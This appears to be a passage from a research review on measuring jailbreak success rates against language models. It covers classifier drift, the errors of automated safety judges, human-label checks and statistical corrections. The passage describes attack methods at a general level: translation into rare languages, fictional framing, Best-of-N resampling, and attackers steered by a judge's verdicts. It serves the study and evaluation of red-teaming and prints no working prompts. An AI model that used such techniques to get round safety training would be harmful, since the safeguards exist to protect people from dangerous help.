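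To preserve some of Perspective's behaviour, Hartmann and colleagues scored texts from 77 datasets between 22 May and 28 August 2026. They published scores for 5.9 million texts, about 96% of the records they tried. Most of the failures were in languages that Perspective doesn't support. Each record has six scores and the time of the query, the closest available substitute for a version number. The archive omits the texts, so users have to match its identifiers to the original datasets.

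RealToxicityPrompts is part of the archive, so researchers can compare its scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026. They could also match the archived scores to the texts and train a new classifier to imitate Perspective. But the imitation would only approximate the summer 2026 version, and its errors on chatbot replies might be different. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models themselves, which would solve this problem for every version Jigsaw still has.

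### Replacements that stay the same

Open-weight classifiers, which anyone can download, prevent scores from changing without notice. If a study keeps the model file and records its settings, others can score the same replies years later. Toxic-BERT is one such classifier, although it inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. A stable classifier also repeats its mistakes, so reproducing a success rate with it is not evidence that the rate is right.

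Safety models such as Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma take a written policy that defines what to flag, so changing the policy can change the verdict even if the model file stays the same. Hartmann and colleagues complain that researchers don't track versions of these policies any more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models. An attack study that uses such a judge should therefore publish the full policy text along with the model's name.

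OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free online service, like Perspective. OpenAI can change the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest", but its *omni-moderation-latest* page also lists a dated snapshot, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, and says that snapshots keep a model's behaviour consistent. Hartmann and colleagues are therefore not quite right to criticise the endpoint for offering only the "latest" name. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation information for developers*, from June 2026, describes the snapshot as still available. Researchers who request it by name, rather than "latest", should avoid the silent retraining that affected Perspective.

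The snapshot remains on OpenAI's servers, however, so OpenAI could withdraw it just as Jigsaw is withdrawing Perspective. OpenAI has also changed the meaning of its scores before. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, it announced a replacement with additional categories and newly calibrated scores, so a threshold chosen for the previous model might not suit the new one. The endpoint also scores thirteen categories of harm, such as hate and violence, instead of general toxicity. A researcher who switches from Perspective must decide which categories count as a success, and that choice could change an attack's measured success rate as much as the drift in Perspective's scores did.

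## Checking the judges of jailbreak attacks against human labels

Attacks on current assistants mostly seek harmful help, such as instructions for a crime, rather than rude replies. Researchers call an attack a jailbreak if it gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. A toxicity classifier is a poor judge of jailbreaks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) notes that a harmful answer can be neutral in tone and that a toxic reply may not answer the request. The judge is now usually a safety classifier trained to recognise harmful compliance, or a general language model with written grading instructions. A cruder method, keyword matching, counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

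The newer judges usually process the request along with the reply, which Perspective API could not do. But many of them still both guide the attack and count its successes.

### A judge that steers the attack it scores

In *ATTCK-R*, Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that talks to its target for up to eight turns and makes up to three attempts at each request. After every reply, OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-20b gives a verdict of no violation, violation or severe violation, which the attacker uses to plan its next message. The same model also determines whether the attack succeeded, because the first verdict of severe violation ends the run as a success.

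To test the judge, the researchers had two doctoral students in cybersecurity label 279 conversation samples:

| | People: violation | People: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 104 | 15 |
| Judge: no violation | 18 | 142 |

The judge wrongly flagged 9.6% of the harmless samples and missed 14.8% of the violations. To be cautious, Rahman and colleagues raised these figures to 12% and 15%, and concluded that the judge's errors shift a success rate by about 2.5 percentage points at most. The error rates imply much larger shifts:

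True rate of 20%: 0.85 × 20% + 0.12 × 80% = 26.6%

True rate of 80%: 0.85 × 80% + 0.12 × 20% = 70.4%

The observed rate is within 2.5 points of the true one only if the true rate is between about 35% and 54%. The attack's average success rate was 70.6%, for which the correction gives

(70.6 − 12) / (85 − 12) ≈ 80%

The paper shows the same calculation but gives the answer as about 70%. Based on the paper's own error rates, the attack's success rate was about 10 percentage points higher than reported. The small number of labels adds an uncertainty of about 7 points either way.

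Even the corrected figure may be wrong, because the validation treated any violation as positive, while a successful attack requires a severe one, and the annotators did not settle their disagreements about severity. The judge also has up to 24 chances per request to report a severe violation by mistake. Rahman and colleagues put the rate of such mistakes at about 5% and conclude that roughly 95% of the successes are genuine, but their calculation allows for only one chance. If the 5% applies to each reply and the mistakes are independent, a target that gave 24 harmless replies would still be counted as successfully attacked 71% of the time. Mistakes within a conversation are probably related, so the real figure should be lower. Rahman and colleagues describe their error bounds as first-order estimates.

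They also argue that their comparisons are reliable because the same judge scored every method. However, ATTCK-R planned its messages around this judge's verdicts, while X-Teaming, its closest competitor, got its feedback from GPT-4o. The judge's mistakes could therefore favour ATTCK-R, which led by only 3.4 points.

### What people made of 6,642 flagged replies

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) report a much larger human check in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They attacked four open models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Their five methods ranged from repeating the request to Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful.

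Most replies were refusals, so labelling all of them would have been too expensive. The researchers had a judge called StrongREJECT score every reply, and people labelled only the ones it flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 of these themselves and hired annotators for the other 4,272. Labellers rated each reply from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or higher counted as harmful. A reply could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work, provided the model was trying to comply.

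People rated only 1,437 (22%) of StrongREJECT's flagged replies harmful, so the other 78% were false positives. (The paper swaps these two percentages.) The 22% depends on how many replies came from each attack, so it is not a general estimate of StrongREJECT's precision.

The researchers then tested four other judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, on 2,746 of these replies. Half were harmful, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The paper reports the judges' average accuracy as both 53% and 57%. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1's replies to unaltered requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

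Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. For JailJudge, another of the four judges, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful reply from Llama 3.1 scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. This probability was lowest for the attack that used a judge's verdicts as part of its objective.

The judges' accuracy was near random on the replies left after StrongREJECT had removed the easy refusals. These were replies that were harmful or that at least one judge rated harmful. A judge can still have high overall accuracy in other studies when many replies are harmless and easy to classify, as in the human check of the ToxicBuddy study. But an attack success rate counts flagged replies, so mistakes about replies that look harmful affect it most.

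### How precision reordered the attacks

Schwinn and colleagues corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision on that attack's replies. In their main example, Best-of-N had the highest rate before the correction and the lowest after it. Invented numbers show how this can happen:

| Attack | Reported rate | Precision | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many attempts per request | 90% | 20% | 18% |
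| Few attempts per request | 50% | 60% | 30% |

Best-of-N is especially vulnerable to the judge's false positives because it chooses among thousands of replies, and each one is another chance for the judge to mistake a failed attack for a success. This is true even though the judge doesn't influence how the attack writes its messages.

The size of the correction is less certain than its direction. Multiplying by precision works if the attack stops at the first flagged reply to each request. If it collects ten, and each has an independent 20% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 89%. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies per request. This helps less if the judge repeats the same mistake on a request, so having people read the flagged replies is safer.

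The correction also does not account for harmful replies that the judge missed. Nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT classified as safe, so its recall on each attack is unknown. If it missed many harmful replies to one attack, that attack's corrected rate would be too low.

Human raters in the study also judged replies from later in the attacks to be no more harmful than earlier ones, which suggests that optimising the attacks did not produce worse content. But the sample excluded most refusals at every stage, so it can't show whether optimisation made refusals less common.

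### Four success rates for the same replies

Judges can also make an attack look much weaker than it is. In June 2026, Gao, in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), tested the HarmBench classifier and three small general-purpose language models on 596 replies that three people had each labelled. The people judged about 270 harmful by majority vote, or 45.3%. The published precision and recall imply that the four judges would report very different success rates for the same replies:

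| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate | Success rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3.0% | 2.7% |

Correcting for precision brings the classifier's rate close to the rate from human labels, because the classifier mostly errs by flagging harmless replies. The correction makes the language models' error worse, because they mostly miss harmful replies and the correction can only lower a rate. Gao recommends publishing the corrected rate with the judge's precision and recall, which would let readers see when the correction has increased the error.

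The HarmBench classifier was 90% accurate on HarmBench's own validation set, far above its results in the study by Schwinn and colleagues. The validation set was not limited to replies that another judge had flagged.

The low recall of the language models is weak evidence about the best current judges, because Gao used models with only 3 to 7 billion parameters and did not tune their instructions. Recall might have been much higher with a larger model or better instructions. Gao also found that all four judges could be made to label harmful replies as safe.

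### Rescoring attacks with other judges

Some disagreements between judges come from different definitions of success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three models with 50 requests each. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Keyword matching counted 96.0% of its attempts as successes, the highest rate of the eight attacks. Qwen3-30B, a language model instructed to check whether the reply was specific and convincing, counted only 2.7%, the lowest rate.

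The researchers read 50 replies from one target and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These replies passed the keyword test because they contained no refusal, but they gave no help. At most 38% of the 50 could have been real successes, although keyword matching gave the attack a 100% success rate on this target.

The 2.7% figure is less certain, because Nguyen and colleagues did not validate Qwen3-30B against human labels. Qwen3-30B was also used in some of the attacks it judged. In one, it rewrote the requests to be more persuasive. That attack had the highest average success rate by Qwen3-30B's verdicts, 52.7%, but only 6.7% by a separate classifier's. Qwen3-30B may have favoured replies to its own messages, or the classifier may have missed harmful replies.

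Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, compared five attacks that work over several turns. They adapted three judges from earlier attack studies and counted a success only if all three agreed. They also tested the attacks with the same limits on retries and messages. For attacks on GPT-4o, the success rates were:

| Attack | Its own judge | All three judges | All three judges, same limits |
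|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Foot-In-The-Door had seemed 12.6 points more successful than Crescendo, but with all three judges it trailed by 47.2 points. The judges from Chain of Attack and Foot-In-The-Door gave only yes-or-no verdicts and were more lenient than the third, which rated replies on a five-point scale.

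Requiring all three judges to agree removes many false positives but also some real successes. If each judge flags 85% of harmful replies and their mistakes are independent, all three will flag the same reply in only 61% of cases. A rate of 17.6% would then correspond to a true rate of up to 29%, still far below the original 86.8%. Some attacks may also have stopped once their own judge flagged a reply, when another turn might have produced one that the other judges flagged too. Without human labels, the three-judge figures are best treated as a stricter measure, not as the true rates.

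### Why one shared judge can still be unfair

Using the same judge for every attack and target removes differences in definition, but the judge may not be equally accurate on all of them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, illustrate this with two chatbots that have the same true attack success rate, 50%. The judge is right about 80% of each chatbot's replies, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. Its recall and false positive rate must differ as follows:

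| | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| Chatbot B | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

The judge misses more successful attacks on Chatbot A and raises more false alarms on Chatbot B. Its accuracy is the same on both, but these errors lower A's measured success rate relative to B's. Researchers who validated the judge by its accuracy could therefore wrongly conclude that Chatbot A is safer.

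Chouldechova and colleagues cite cases where judges' error rates probably differ. Earlier researchers noticed that their judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harmful compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Attacks can also change the error rate. Adding nonsense text to a request may cause the target model to write nonsense, which some judges mistake for a harmful answer.

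More recent results are similar. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that agreement between automatic judges and people varied with the target model. For two of the targets, two newer judges gave success rates about 30% apart.

The argument applies to the requests as well as the replies. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported success rates above 80% for political requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Of the ten requests in that category, they found only one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Another category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A judge can correctly mark such a request as answered, but the answer is hardly evidence that the model is unsafe.

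### What the proposed remedies correct

Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping the final judge separate from the one that guides the attack. A separate judge exposes mistakes peculiar to the first, but judges share many mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found that judges were almost unanimously wrong on some kinds of request. On replies that all the other judges had misjudged, the one remaining judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. More judges of the same kind therefore can't replace human labels.

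Human labels are most useful when they come from the replies under study. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compared several judges with human labels before choosing one, both with and without defences on the target. The HarmBench classifier agreed best with the labels in both settings, so the defences did not change the choice of judge. Chouldechova and colleagues go further and recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each target and attack.

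The number of human labels limits the precision of any corrected rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that having the judge assess more replies reduces the uncertainty in the observed rate but not in the judge's error rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, estimated one of these error rates from only three human labels. Three of the four rates corrected with that estimate were below zero.

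*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares two ways to use the labels. The epidemiologists' correction needs only the judge's recall and false positive rate, so a team can reuse the same labels for a new target if it assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Chouldechova and colleagues give reasons to doubt that assumption. The alternative starts from the human rate in a random sample of the replies under study. In its simplest form, it is

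estimated rate = human rate in the sample + (judge's rate on all replies − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose people find that 30% of 200 sampled replies are harmful. The judge flags 36% of the sample and 33% of all the replies. The estimated harmful share of all the replies is then 30 + (33 − 36) = 27%. This method doesn't require the judge to make the same errors elsewhere, but each attack and target needs its own human-labeled sample.

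Neither method makes a comparison fair if one attack gets more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack chose the best of 392 replies to each request, while the older one got a single reply. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent replies would succeed 98% of the time.

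They also tested whether an elaborate attack was needed. They sent each unaltered request to Llama 2 fifty times, with a setting that makes its replies more random, and at least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. A fair baseline for any new attack is therefore the plain request with the same number of attempts.

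Repetition increases false positives in the baseline too. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times, keyword matching classified all 50 as successful, a classifier 80% and Qwen3-30B 50%. The researchers read the responses informally and judged 42% successful. Much of the apparent success was false, but repetition alone still seems to have bypassed the model's safeguards on a substantial share of requests.

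Giving attacks the same limit on attempts can reverse their ranking. On one target, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, against 32% for an attack that sets it in a fictional story. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both to five replies per request, the rates were 16% and 66%. The rewriting attack had fewer replies than before, and the story attack had more. The rewriting attack also had one starting point instead of five, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. The researchers suggest reporting success rates for several numbers of attempts, which would show where the order changes.

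### When a good judge is enough

Some judges come close to human labels without any correction. Mu tested six judges on two human-labelled collections, running all but the HarmBench classifier on the same 27-billion-parameter language model. The most accurate, JADES, breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the replies in one collection and 95.2% in the other.

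The second collection is the fairer test, because the creators of JADES built the first. It contains 330 replies to eight attacks, none of them outright refusals. The published figures imply these results for three of the judges:

| | Replies counted as successes | Success rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 22.1% | – |
| JADES | 77 | 23.3% | 87% |
| StrongREJECT | 80 | 24.2% | 81% |
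| JailbreakBench | 85 | 25.8% | 65% |

All three are within four points of the human rate. A third of the replies that the JailbreakBench judge flagged were harmless, but it also missed enough successes that the two kinds of error largely cancelled out. The errors may not cancel out for each attack separately, or for an attack like Best-of-N that searches thousands of replies for one the judge will flag.

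The formula for the observed rate gives a simple test of how much a judge's errors could matter. If two attacks have the same true rate, the gap between their observed rates is

true rate × difference in recall + (1 − true rate) × difference in false positive rate

If two attacks have the same true success rate, the gap between their judged success rates is a weighted average of two differences between the attacks, one in the judge's recall and one in its false positive rate. The gap therefore can't exceed the larger of the two. If recall and false positive rate each vary by at most 15 points between attacks, an observed gap of 40 points must reflect a real difference in success, apart from sampling error. Researchers still need some human labels to know how much the error rates vary, but they don't need the exact rates.

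The differences between current models can be much larger than that. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models available in July 2026 with 500 expert-designed attacks. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. They found 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

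No plausible judge error would explain why 385 attacks counted as universal jailbreaks on Grok and none did on Claude. If Grok's replies were actually harmless, the judge would have to wrongly flag more than three-quarters of them for each of the 385 attacks. It would have to miss at least a quarter of the successes to hide an attack that always worked on Claude. The exact counts are less certain, because a modest error could push an attack with a true success rate of 80% below the 75% cut-off.

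ATTCK-R's lead of 3.4 points over X-Teaming doesn't pass the same test. If the judge's recall and false positive rate were both 3.4 points higher for ATTCK-R, the two attacks could be equally effective. The 279 labels are too few to rule this out, since the margin of error on the judge's overall false positive rate alone is about 4.6 points either way.
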